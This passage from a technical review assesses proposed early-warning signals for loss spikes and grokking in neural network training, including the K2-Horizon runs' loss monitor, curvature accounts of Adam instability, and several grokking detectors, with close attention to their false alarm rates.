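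Spikes in the K2-Horizon models were timed differently from those in the previous project. *K2-V2* describes a dense model with 70 billion weights, whose learning rate fell along a cosine curve over 1.25 million steps. The vast majority of its spikes came in the first 40% of training. The closest K2-Horizon counterpart, the 32B model, had the same peak learning rate but kept it to the end, and only 52% of its spike episodes came in the first 40%. The 0.9B model, the only K2-Horizon model whose learning rate decayed during pretraining, had 91% of its episodes there. The team suspects that a constant high learning rate lets spikes persist. The results are consistent with this, but the models also differ in size and training data.

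The K2-V2 team also used two generic statistics, the loss and the norm of the weights, for a decision unrelated to spikes. Both stopped changing once the learning rate fell below 1% of its peak, so the team held the learning rate at that level for the rest of pretraining.

### What the gradient norm predicted

The K2-Horizon team modelled the probability that a spike begins at a given step from the gradient norm at earlier steps. They controlled for how recent and frequent earlier spikes were and for the time since the last restart. When the logarithm of the gradient norm over the previous ten steps was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in phase 1 and 1.8 times in phase 2. Gradient norms from 11 to 100 steps earlier made no measurable difference in either phase.

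Even in those last ten steps the signal is weak. On the accepted trajectory of phase 1, a spike began about once every 2,500 steps. A gradient norm three standard deviations above normal would multiply the odds by 1.9³, or about 7, but the chance of a spike beginning at that step would still be only about 1 in 370. The rise also comes so close to the spike that it may be part of it, which is why the team doesn't count it as an independent warning. The team used the norm from before clipping, so clipping can't have hidden an earlier rise.

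This is a fairly strong negative result for the most common generic statistic in training logs. But it covers only the norm of the whole gradient over a 100-step horizon, so a slower warning, or one confined to a few layers, could still exist.

### The monitor that ran during training

The automatic monitor on the 375B run used only the training loss. Every 30 minutes it read the last 35 minutes of losses and applied two tests:

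- If ten consecutive losses were all above 0.97 and the largest was above 1.2, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble began.
- If five consecutive losses were all above 0.95 and the largest was above 0.99, it only sent a notification.

The ten-step requirement makes the monitor ignore brief spikes, from which the model usually recovers on its own. In phase 1, for example, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, a z-score of about 15, but this had no lasting effect.

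The thresholds are absolute, so they suit only one range of losses. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of phase 1. The new data in phase 2 raised it to 1.10 at first, and it still averaged 0.98 at the end of that phase. With these thresholds, the second test would have sent a notification almost every time it ran. The team acknowledges that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts. A z-score adjusts to the new level without retuning once its window has filled with new readings.

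This kind of monitor detects spikes after they start, and restarting the run may not solve the problem. Near step 199,555 of phase 1, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Across ten such resumptions, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked there or within four steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and this time the run passed the same point without a spike. But more spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past them. The team deliberately set no limit on repeated resumptions, because an engineer can tell from repeated failures at one step that the checkpoint needs attention.

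These repeats suggest that the checkpoint at step 199,500 was already vulnerable to the batches that followed, at least 38 steps before the loss spiked. Some signal computed from the weights or the optimiser's internal state might therefore have warned of the spike when the gradient norm did not.

Some changes in a model also don't show up in the loss. In a later stage of training, the 3.7B model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next. The loss did not spike during that time.

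### A dimension estimate against plain statistics

A more elaborate summary of the loss might reveal a warning that its level does not. Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, tried one from the theory of dynamical systems. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens gave conditions under which a record of one number over time is enough to reconstruct the motion of the whole system that produced it. The reconstruction uses delay vectors, which are short sequences of readings treated as points in space:

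u_t = (x_t, x_{t+τ}, …, x_{t+(E−1)τ})

The readings x are standardised within a window, τ is the gap between readings, and E is the number of readings in each vector. For loss spikes, Karlov and Kravatskiy used windows of 500 readings of the log loss with τ = 1 and E = 20, so each vector is a run of 20 consecutive readings and each window yields 481 points in 20-dimensional space.

If a system repeats a simple cycle, its points lie on a closed curve, which has one dimension. More complicated motion fills a surface or a shape of higher dimension. The number of neighbours around a point shows which it is. On a curve, doubling the search radius takes in about twice as many neighbours, on a surface about four times as many, and in *d* dimensions about 2^d times as many. The estimate turns this into a formula:

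d = [n(k − 1) − 1] / Σ_i Σ_j ln(r_ik / r_ij)

Here *n* is the number of points, r_ij is the distance from point *i* to its *j*th nearest neighbour, and the inner sum runs over *j* from 1 to k − 1, with k = 20. If the number of neighbours within distance r grows in proportion to r^d, the average of the logarithms is 1/d, so dividing the number of logarithms by their sum gives *d*. The search skips any neighbour whose sequence starts within 19 steps of the point's own, because the two sequences would share readings.

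The estimate works well on signals of known dimension. It gives 1.11 for a sum of four harmonics of one note, whose true dimension is 1, and 3.92 for a sum of four unrelated tones, whose true dimension is 4. Unlike a cycle, however, a training loss may never return to the same state. The theory also doesn't predict how the dimension should change before a spike, so the alarm threshold has to come from data.

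Karlov and Kravatskiy trained two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 97, using four training configurations. They chose the thresholds on four runs of each configuration and tested them on four more. They defined a spike, roughly, as a rise in the loss to at least ten times its recent median, and counted a warning if it came in the 500 steps before the spike. They put twenty other statistics through the same procedure, with a limit of two false alarms per 10,000 steps on the runs used to choose the thresholds. The table shows some of the results on the test runs.

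| Statistic | Spikes caught, of 23 | False alarms per 10,000 steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness of the loss | 23 | 2.44 | 0.960 |
| Minimum loss since the last check | 23 | 2.34 | 0.946 |
| Dimension estimate of the loss | 22 | 2.44 | 0.949 |
| Minimum gradient norm since the last check | 22 | 2.34 | 0.917 |
| Spectral entropy of the loss | 21 | 2.02 | 0.962 |
| Minimum weight norm since the last check | 14 | 3.40 | 0.716 |
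| Maximum attention logit | 4 | 1.70 | 0.645 |

Roughness is the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes in the log loss, divided by the standard deviation of the log loss. A difference of one spike is too small to show that roughness is better than the dimension estimate, but the dimension estimate is more elaborate and clearly did no better.

Roughness is also closely related to a signal from theory, rising autocorrelation, which is one of the standard signs of critical slowing down. If neighbouring readings of a steady series have correlation φ, the roughness equals √(2(1 − φ)), so the low roughness that triggers the rule's warning means high autocorrelation. A steady drift in the loss would lower the roughness too, so the result doesn't show that critical slowing down causes these spikes.

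The warnings are much better than chance. A rule that fired at random 2.44 times per 10,000 steps would fire in the 500 steps before a spike only about 12% of the time. But false alarms are common. The published rates imply about 94,000 scored steps, so each of these two rules gave about 23 false alarms, or roughly one for every spike it caught. At the same rate, a 450,000-step run would have about 110 false alarms.

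Karlov and Kravatskiy entered the dimension estimate in many other contests, using various logged quantities. These are some of the results, with a rival from each contest:

| Task | Dimension estimate | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Notice frozen layers, pruned weights or a lower learning rate in a small image classifier | 27 of 28 caught, no false alarms | Normalised step-to-step change: 28 of 28, no false alarms |
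| The same, with the time of the change varied | 19 of 30 caught, alarms in 5 of 10 unchanged runs | Mean absolute change: 30 of 30, no alarms |
| Apply a detector from one digit classifier to other settings | 26 of 87 caught, 10 false alarms in 58 runs | Relative spread around a trend: 85 of 87, 9 false alarms |
| Time 6 extra checks on a text model that loses and regains information | 18 of 41 changes found | Regular checks: 12 |
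| The same with 12 extra checks | 28 of 41 | Regular checks: 38 |
| Pick the best of 29 image encoders without using labels | 0.41 points below the best | Correlation dimension: 0.75 points |
| Choose a forecasting method for a neuron's activity | Error 0.036 | Lowest validation error: 0.041 |
| Choose a controller for a simulated walker with faulty motors | Reward 4.31 | Spectral entropy: 4.48 |
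| Decide when to lower the learning rate | Accuracy 57.4% | Fixed late reduction: 59.0% |
| Decide when to reset a network between tasks | Accuracy 87.3% | Resets based on inactive neurons: 88.0% |

The dimension estimate did better in three of these ten comparisons. Two of those results, on forecasting error and on how well the two dimension measures rank the encoders, are uncertain because the confidence intervals for the differences include zero. In the third, on the timing of checks, the advantage disappeared when more checks were available. The estimate also had one success outside the table, on a larger image network. With the threshold from the small classifier, it detected all six cases in which the researchers froze most of the network, with no false alarms, but it missed pruning and learning-rate cuts.

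The contest in which the time of the change varied is the most relevant to live monitoring. The threshold had worked almost perfectly when every change came at step 4,000, the same step as in the runs used to choose it. When the time varied, half of the unchanged runs set off false alarms. Testing at one fixed point in training can therefore badly underestimate the false alarm rate over a whole run.

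### The curvature account of spikes in Adam

For plain gradient descent, a step overshoots when the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate η. Most language models instead train with Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps a moving average of the squared gradient *g* for each weight,

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

and divides that weight's update by √v. This division, called preconditioning, gives weights with small recent gradients a larger effective learning rate. For a single weight with curvature λ, and leaving out momentum, training becomes unstable when

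λ / √v > 2/η

Adam can therefore become unstable even if the curvature never changes, because *v* shrinks when the gradients shrink. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, raises the limit by a factor of (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ sets how much of the past average to keep. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, this factor is 19 and the limit is 38/η. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* tests this on the loss θ²/2, whose curvature is always 1. Over a range of learning rates, η/√v reached about 38 just before each spike. For a full network, the same reasoning applies to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's rescaling.

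The paper attributes the size of the spikes to a delay in *v*. When training becomes unstable, the gradients grow, which should increase *v* and shrink the steps. But if β₂ is close to 1, the old average dominates and *v* keeps falling. In one simulation with β₂ = 0.99, the curvature passed the threshold at step 782, but *v* didn't start to rise until step 845. With β₂ = 0.5 and less momentum, *v* responded immediately and the loss only oscillated. If the new gradients are negligible, *v* takes about 693 steps to halve at β₂ = 0.999 and about 14 steps at β₂ = 0.95.

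As a predictor, the largest eigenvalue gives false alarms. In a small network trained with Adam, it exceeded the threshold ten times, but there were only seven spikes. The unstable direction matters only once the updates point along it, so the paper also measures the curvature along the gradient. For plain gradient descent with Hessian *H*, the change in loss over one step is approximately

ΔL ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

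This is positive when gᵀHg/‖g‖², the curvature along the gradient, exceeds 2/η. With the Hessian adjusted for Adam, spikes in the small network occurred only when this condition held. The match is less impressive than it seems, because the condition itself approximates whether the next step will raise the loss. The condition also gives very little warning. In another network, the largest eigenvalue crossed the threshold at epoch 179, but the curvature along the gradient didn't cross it until epoch 184, when the spike began. The largest eigenvalue therefore gave five epochs of warning, but it also gives false alarms.

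Random batches make the measurement noisier. For a transformer with 10 million weights, the paper reduces the noise by taking the smallest of the values at steps t − 1, t and t + 1. This smoothed signal matched all seven spikes in the run. But predicting a spike at step t this way requires the value from step t + 1, so in a live run the signal would come a step late. The evidence so far supports the curvature criterion more as an explanation of spikes than as a way to forecast them.

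The theory also suggests lowering β₂, which made spikes less frequent in the language model with 187 million weights. However, all the K2-Horizon models already used β₂ = 0.95, which the paper cites as an example of good current practice, and the 375B model still had 154 episodes on its accepted trajectory. Either a delay of a few dozen steps is enough to cause a spike in a model of that size, or those spikes have other causes as well. The theory does fit the timing of spikes across the K2-Horizon models, since a falling learning rate raises the threshold 2/η. The paper also proves, for a simple quadratic loss, that gradually decaying the learning rate can't prevent the instability if β₂ is close enough to 1.

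According to this account, the gradients in some layers should shrink before a spike, followed by *v*, and the gradient should rise only once the instability has begun. The 187-million-weight model showed this pattern in the one spike that the paper examines layer by layer. An alarm for an unusually large total gradient would miss the early shrinkage, so a monitor based on this mechanism would track the gradient norm of each layer separately and flag small values.

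The other obstacle has been the amount of computation required. The paper describes its eigenvalue calculations as demanding for models much larger than 200 million weights. The critical sharpness of Kalra and colleagues measures nearly the same thing with far less computation, so it is an obvious candidate for a test on large runs that includes a count of false alarms.

### Attention logits and rounding errors

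Earlier work used some runs to forecast instability in others. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that small models trained at high learning rates fail in the same ways as large models trained at ordinary learning rates. They recorded the largest attention logit at step 2,000 in models of several sizes, and every run with a value above 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve of this value against model size, which predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged, with a logit close to the predicted value.

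This is good practice because the prediction came before the run. Wortsman and colleagues also tested whether large logits are harmful by themselves by forcing them up in a network with 10 million weights. The loss began to worsen at logits of about 1,000, and at 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention layers. But they made only one prediction in advance, and it concerned slow divergence, where the loss worsens gradually, rather than sudden spikes.

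The result is now mainly of historical interest for monitoring. Many developers normalise the vectors that produce the attention logits, which removes this failure. The threshold also varies between settings, and the later study of noisy training data put it at 4,000. In Karlov and Kravatskiy's test on small transformers, the maximum attention logit was the worst of the 21 statistics, and a measure derived from one mechanism is of little use when a different one causes the failure.

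A more recent paper, *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026), studied runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. Adam tends to make the average of the output logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token, drift away from zero. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between logits. But training usually uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which becomes less precise as numbers grow. Its values are 1/128 apart between 1 and 2 but 4 apart between 512 and 1,024, so smaller differences between logits disappear.

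Chen and colleagues recomputed the logits in 32-bit precision during training and measured the error in the 16-bit values. In models with 28 million weights, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Lower precision in the output layer made training fail sooner, while runs with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable on all five seeds. The overall size of the logits grew in the stable runs too, so an alarm based on size alone could easily have fired in them. The rounding error is therefore the more promising signal, but using it would still require setting a threshold and counting false alarms. The experiments used a learning rate of 0.1, hundreds of times higher than in the large K2-Horizon runs, and Chen and colleagues caution that the findings may not fully transfer to larger models.

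### Why spikes in small grokking models may be easier to foresee

In the small transformers that learned modular addition, a standard grokking task, warning signs often appeared in the 500 steps before a spike. In the 375B model, the gradient norm gave at most ten steps of warning. The studies tested different signals over different horizons, which explains part of the difference but can't explain all of it, because a statistic of the gradient norm caught 22 of the 23 spikes in the small models. Spikes were also more frequent in the large run, at about one per 2,500 steps in phase 1 compared with one per 5,600 steps in the small models, so rarity doesn't explain the shorter warning.

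The size of the spikes probably matters, because a large spike is more likely to have a visible build-up. The small-model study counted only spikes that raised the loss about tenfold or more, while a typical spike in phase 1 of the 375B run raised it by roughly a quarter.

The data also make the small models' logs easier to read. There are only 9,409 pairs of numbers modulo 97, and most of the configurations trained on 30% of them. With batches of 256, the model processes the equivalent of its entire training set about every 11 steps. Once it has learned the examples, its loss varies little from batch to batch, so a small change in the pattern stands out. A language model keeps training on new text, some of it unusual, which adds noise to both the loss and the gradient.

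The causes may differ as well. Spikes in grokking models often belong to a recurring pattern called the slingshot, in which the last layer's weights grow rapidly and then level off as the loss jumps. Chen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that trace the pattern to rounding errors in the gradient. One of them also examined GPT-style language models and found abnormal logit growth but no slingshot spikes. A repeated cycle that builds up slowly is much easier to learn from earlier runs than an abrupt failure.

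In their own language models, Chen and colleagues found that fast spikes were very sensitive to individual tokens. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping the batches that set off a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next spike. This suggests that a spike needs both a vulnerable model and a triggering batch. If so, an internal signal could show that the risk is high, but it couldn't predict the exact step without knowledge of the upcoming data.

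Finally, the thresholds for the small models came from runs with the same four configurations as the test runs. A developer training a model as large as the 375B one has no earlier runs of the same configuration from which to learn a threshold. But the Institute of Foundation Models has published the training logs of all six K2-Horizon models. Researchers could use them to set a roughness threshold on the smaller models, then apply it unchanged to the largest and count the warnings and false alarms.

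## Warning signals for delayed generalisation on small algorithmic tasks

Modular addition, the task on which loss spikes proved fairly easy to predict, is also the usual test for signals that might warn of grokking. The plateau between memorising and generalising can last thousands of steps. During this time, the training and test accuracy curves do not show whether the model will ever generalise, but an internal signal might.

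### Measures built from a known circuit

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute (a + b) mod 113, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, all in one batch, so each epoch was a single step. It soon got every training example right, but its test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

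To find out how the finished model did the sums, the team applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the vectors that represent the input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant there, and the rest of the network relied on five of them. For a frequency *k*, let w = 2πk/113. The model represents *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle, and does the same for *b*. It then combines the two using the identity

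cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and its matching version for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct. A single wave also scores some wrong answers highly, but the five waves all peak together only at the right one. The sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing all the others lowered it by 70%.

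This knowledge gave Nanda and colleagues two mechanism-derived measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the model's outputs keep only the five key frequencies. It falls as the circuit forms, even if memorised answers still dominate the full output.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the outputs lack those five frequencies. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so a model that relies on them hardly suffers. A model that relies on the circuit gets much worse.

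For the first 1,400 epochs, the excluded loss fell with the training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss dropped suddenly only after epoch 9,400, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. Both changes therefore began thousands of epochs before the model visibly generalised.

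Nobody could have computed either measure during that run, because both need the five key frequencies, which the team read from the finished network. The team also tracked how unevenly the Fourier components were sized, which doesn't require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using. But the unevenness rose sharply only after epoch 9,400, when the test loss was already dropping. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't predict when the transition will happen. According to Barez and colleagues, progress measures have been demonstrated most completely on grokking, so even the best example of the method explains a transition without predicting it.

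### Oscillations in the early loss

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to use the first few hundred training steps to predict which learning rates and weight decay strengths lead to grokking, without training every model to the end. They had noticed that the loss tends to oscillate in models that grok. They took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend and computed the energy of what remained, which is essentially its variance. Over a grid of learning rates and weight decay strengths, their heat map of this energy looks similar to their heat map of test accuracy at step 10,000.

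The evidence is the resemblance between the two maps, and there is no alarm threshold whose accuracy could be scored. The resemblance is also hard to interpret because the learning rate and weight decay affect both maps, so the forecast may come from these settings alone, as with Yang's β/β_c ratio. A fairer test would use runs with identical settings and different outcomes. Notsawo and colleagues also found that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without producing grokking. They suggest that either a positive or a negative correlation with generalisation could be informative, so the direction of the prediction is not fixed before the results are known.

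### The loss-landscape defect

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal that anyone can compute during a run without knowing the circuit. It measures whether the order of two training batches matters. Starting from the current weights, take one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, and call the result θ_AB. Return to the starting weights and take the steps in the opposite order to get θ_BA. The "commutator defect" is

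D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights and η is a fixed step size of 0.001. If the loss had no curvature, the gradients would be the same everywhere, the order would make no difference, and *D* would be zero. For small steps, the distance on top is approximately η²‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖, where H_A and H_B are the Hessians for each batch, so more curvature means a larger defect.

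However, *D* also rises when gradients shrink, even if the curvature stays the same. Each term in the numerator contains one gradient, while the denominator multiplies two together, so making the gradients ten times smaller would make *D* ten times larger. Gradients usually shrink once a model has memorised its data, so a rise in *D* need not mean that the curvature has grown.

For each reading, Xu takes the median of five measurements on fresh batches, which requires 20 forward and backward passes. A reading every 100 steps therefore adds about 20% to training computation, and one every 500 steps adds about 4%. The alarm goes off when a reading exceeds both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three readings.

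The tests used two tasks. In the first, a small transformer trained on only 50 sequences predicts how many brackets are open at each position in a sequence of 24. The second is SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into a series of actions. A run counted as having grokked when its test accuracy was at least 98% in three evaluations in a row. On the bracket task, 15 of 16 runs grokked. Xu reports that the alarm came first in 14 of them, although the run-by-run results list a positive lead time for all 15. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came first in 11.

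The defect misses few transitions, but each of the two tasks had only one run that never grokked, and Xu doesn't report whether the alarm went off in either run. Even if it stayed silent in both, that would be weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, since a rule with a 50% false alarm rate would do the same a quarter of the time. Xu reports "no false positives" among six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the controls grokked. The false alarm rate depends on how many of them set off the alarm.

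Xu (2026), in the companion study *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, trained models on six arithmetic operations modulo 97, with three seeds each. Four operations grokked, and the alarm preceded grokking in all 12 runs, by 1,117 steps on average. The other two operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never grokked, but their defects still reached 30 to 50 times the baseline, far above the tenfold threshold. Unless the absolute limit of 20 stopped the alarm from firing, most or all of these runs would count as false alarms. The defect eventually grew at least 513-fold in every grokking run and at most 47-fold in the others, so a higher threshold could separate them. But Xu notes that this gap is visible only in retrospect, because the early curves of the two groups overlap.

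The lead times also depend heavily on how grokking is defined. In a second analysis of the same seeds and learning rates, Xu counted a run as grokked when its test accuracy first reached 95%. The alarms went off at the same steps, but the average lead fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 on the bracket task and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN.

Xu's other main finding is that lead time grows faster than the time to grokking, as a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN and 1.13 on the bracket task. An alarm with no information about timing would produce a very similar power law. If an alarm always goes off at step 1,000, a run that groks at step 2,000 has a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that groks at step 100,000 has a lead of 99,000. The lead grows 99-fold while the time to grokking grows 50-fold, which gives an exponent of about 1.17. The real alarms on SCAN all fell between steps 700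 and 3,000, while grokking happened anywhere between steps 1,700 and 115,000. The law also can't be used as a forecast, because an observer would need to know the grokking time already to calculate the lead.

Xu's interventions provide better evidence about causes. Suppressing the part of the gradient that points outside the main directions of weight movement delayed or prevented grokking on all three kinds of task. Increasing the defect sped up grokking on the bracket task but had no effect on modular arithmetic. A process that is necessary for grokking can still be a poor warning signal if it also occurs in runs that never grok.

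### Spectral warnings

Spectral signals break a set of vectors into independent directions and measure how much of the variation lies along each. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, apply this to the activations just before a transformer's output layer. If p_k is the share of the variance in direction *k*, and there are *d* directions, the normalised spectral entropy is

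H = −(Σ p_k ln p_k) / ln d

It equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies in one direction. A model that has found the rule should need fewer directions than one that has memorised examples.

Truong and colleagues trained ten one-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and computed *H* every 200 steps. It fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 when the model generalised, around step 14,360. An alarm set to go off when *H* dropped by more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps went off before generalisation in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average. On a harder task, combining permutations of five objects, the same rule gave a warning in only five of ten runs. They attribute this to the shorter training time, which left little room for a 1,000-step window.

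The paper also presents 0.609 as a critical threshold that the entropy crosses before grokking. But 0.609 is the average entropy at the moment of grokking, so it comes from the event it is supposed to predict. At least one run still had an entropy of 0.654 at that moment. If the entropy declines steadily, as the paper reports, that run can't have crossed 0.609 before grokking.

A formula based on the distance to this threshold predicts the time remaining until grokking to within about 6,000 steps either way, which is a wide margin when grokking occurs at step 14,360. The paper also reports an error of 3.2% on held-out seeds, but that is for a forecast made just before grokking, when answering "now" would have been at least as accurate. The distance explained 51% of the variance in remaining time, compared with 7% for the weight norm. The comparison left out the number of steps already taken,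 an obvious predictor to test because the remaining time in any run falls by one with each step.

Truong and colleagues did not test any alarm on runs that never grok, so their results give no false alarm rate. In one side experiment, two of 30 runs failed to grok, and in both the entropy stayed above the threshold. This is mildly encouraging, although the experiment deliberately interfered with the entropy. However, in simpler networks without attention, the entropy collapsed even though the networks never grokked.

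A measure derived from the mechanism did better in those simpler networks. Truong and colleagues used a Fourier score, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the main directions of the activations match waves of any frequency. Unlike restricted loss, this score doesn't need the final model's frequencies, so an observer could compute it during training. It rose from about 0.25 to 0.62 before grokking in the transformers, but was only about 0.05 at the end of training in the networks without attention. The entropy fell in both kinds of network, so only the Fourier score distinguished them. However, using the score requires knowing in advance that the solution will consist of waves.

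Xu's arithmetic study tests a spectral signal with a proper set of comparison runs. The signal is the gap between the second and third largest eigenvalues computed from a window of ten recent weight updates. The gap shrank in all 12 grokking runs, by a factor of about 40 on average, and in only one of 12 matched runs without weight decay. However, the shrinkage is the ratio of the gap's early peak to its value at the grokking step, so it can't be calculated until grokking has happened. The contrast between the two sets of runs may also reflect only the difference in weight decay. The order of spectral changes also varies by task. One direction came to dominate the attention weights before grokking in modular arithmetic, but after grokking on SCAN and the bracket task.

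*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) uses a theory-derived method to predict when runs will grok. It fits two constants in one training configuration, then applies them to 46 runs in 14 other configurations. One version of the forecast needs only those constants and a measurement from early in training. Predicting runs in other configurations is a stricter test than fitting and scoring a formula on the same runs, but all 46 runs grokked, so the test can't measure how often the method would predict grokking in runs that never grok. False alarms are why a spectral probe in Howe's grokking benchmark failed its pre-registered confirmation, despite a lead of 34,200 steps.

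### The distributional residual

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, do count false alarms. Their signal is a generic statistic in the sense that it requires no knowledge of the circuit, though it is more elaborate than a norm. It measures how badly a simple linear rule describes recent changes in the model's answers:

1. Every two steps, record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
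2. Summarise those 100 numbers by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. This keeps the shape of the distribution, which an average would lose.
3. Join several consecutive summaries into one longer vector, ξ_t, similar to the delay vectors used to estimate the dimension of a loss curve.
4. Within a window of training, normally 500 steps, find the matrix *A* for which Aξ_t best approximates the next vector, ξ_{t+1}. Keep only its leading components.
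5. Start from the first vector in the window and apply the simplified rule repeatedly to reconstruct the rest. Call the reconstructed vectors ξ̂_t.

The residual is the relative error of that reconstruction:

Res = √(Σ‖ξ_t − ξ̂_t‖²) / √(Σ‖ξ_t‖²)

A small residual means the distribution of answers is changing regularly, while a large one means the linear rule has failed, which should happen when the model is reorganising how it produces answers. The chosen alarm requires the residual to exceed ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

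The test used transformers learning addition modulo 97, and the event was test accuracy first passing 99%. Across four new seeds and several weight decay settings, five runs grokked and 12 had not generalised when training ended at step 6,000. Wang and colleagues left out the runs with the strongest weight decay, which generalised early without a long plateau. The table gives their published rates as numbers of runs.

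| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught, of 5 | False alarms, of 12 other runs | Share of alarms that were correct | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 times baseline once | 5 | 11 | 31% | 1,774 |
| Above 10 times baseline in two windows in a row (chosen rule) | 4 | 6 | 40% | 1,068 |
| Above 20 times baseline once | 2 | 3 | 40% | not given |

The chosen rule detected four of the five grokking runs (80%) and raised a false alarm in six of the other 12 (50%). So 40% of its alarms were correct, a small improvement on the 29% that an alarm firing in every run would achieve. The improvement could be due to chance, since ten alarms placed at random among the 17 runs would catch at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time. The 95% intervals that Wang and colleagues report are wide, at 28% to 99.5% for the share of grokking runs detected and 21% to 79% for the false alarm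 rate.

The paper's headline AUROC of 0.93 gives a very different impression. The five grokking runs and 12 others form 60 pairs, and the score ranked the grokking run higher in 56 of them. The paper can't be quite right to describe the rules in the table as different cut-offs of the same detector. The strictest rule catches 40% of events at a false alarm rate of 25%. On a curve through that point, the share caught can't exceed 40% at any lower false alarm rate, so the AUROC is at most 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Most likely, the AUROC is based on rankings of whole runs, while the table counts an alarm as true only if it came before the event. If so, part of the 0.93 may reflect residuals that rose during or after grokking, too late for a warning.

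The same rule raised no alarms on a second set of runs, which used four seeds from the researchers' earlier work and included five grokking runs and 11 others. Over both sets, it caught four of ten grokking runs and raised false alarms in six of the 23 others. Wang and colleagues had not tuned the rule on either set, and they report the failure as a sign that the threshold is not calibrated. Setting the threshold would take far more than eight seeds, because it fired in more than half the runs for one group of seeds and in none for the other.

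The weight norm, which takes almost no computation, was much better than the residual at identifying which runs grokked. Scoring the same 22 runs by each signal's highest value during the run gave an AUROC of 0.98 for the norm and 0.41 for the residual, which is slightly worse than guessing. The residual's earlier figure of 0.93 used a different scoring method, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.41. The norm's success may mostly reflect the weight decay setting, which acts directly on the norm and largely determines whether these models grok within 6,000 steps.

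The ranking reversed for timing. Wang and colleagues chose a threshold for each signal that gave a 50% false alarm rate on the reused seeds, then applied it to a small test set with four grokking runs. The residual caught three of the four, with a median lead of about 270 steps, while the norm raised no alarms. They caution that a fair comparison would need thresholds better suited to each signal. They also found that adding the same noise to the weights disrupted training about three times as much in windows with a high residual, which suggests that a high residual marks a fragile period.

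Acting on the alarm brought no clear benefit. In one experiment, the researchers halved the learning rate as soon as the residual alarm fired. One of the ten runs then failed to grok, and the others showed no reliable speed-up. Halving the learning rate at a fixed or random step caused no failures.

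## The local learning coefficient as a detector of training stages

Researchers tuned most of the grokking signals on tasks they already understood. The local learning coefficient instead comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's general theory of models in which many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Neural networks are such models, so in principle the coefficient can reveal a change in any network, even when nobody knows the circuit.

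### What the coefficient measures

Take a point w* at the bottom of a dip in the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As the tolerance ε falls, this volume shrinks, and the coefficient λ is the rate at which it does so. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where *c* is a constant. (Some dips add a logarithmic factor, which doesn't change λ.) Equivalently, λ is the limit of log₂[V(ε)/V(ε/2)], the number of times the volume halves when the tolerance halves.

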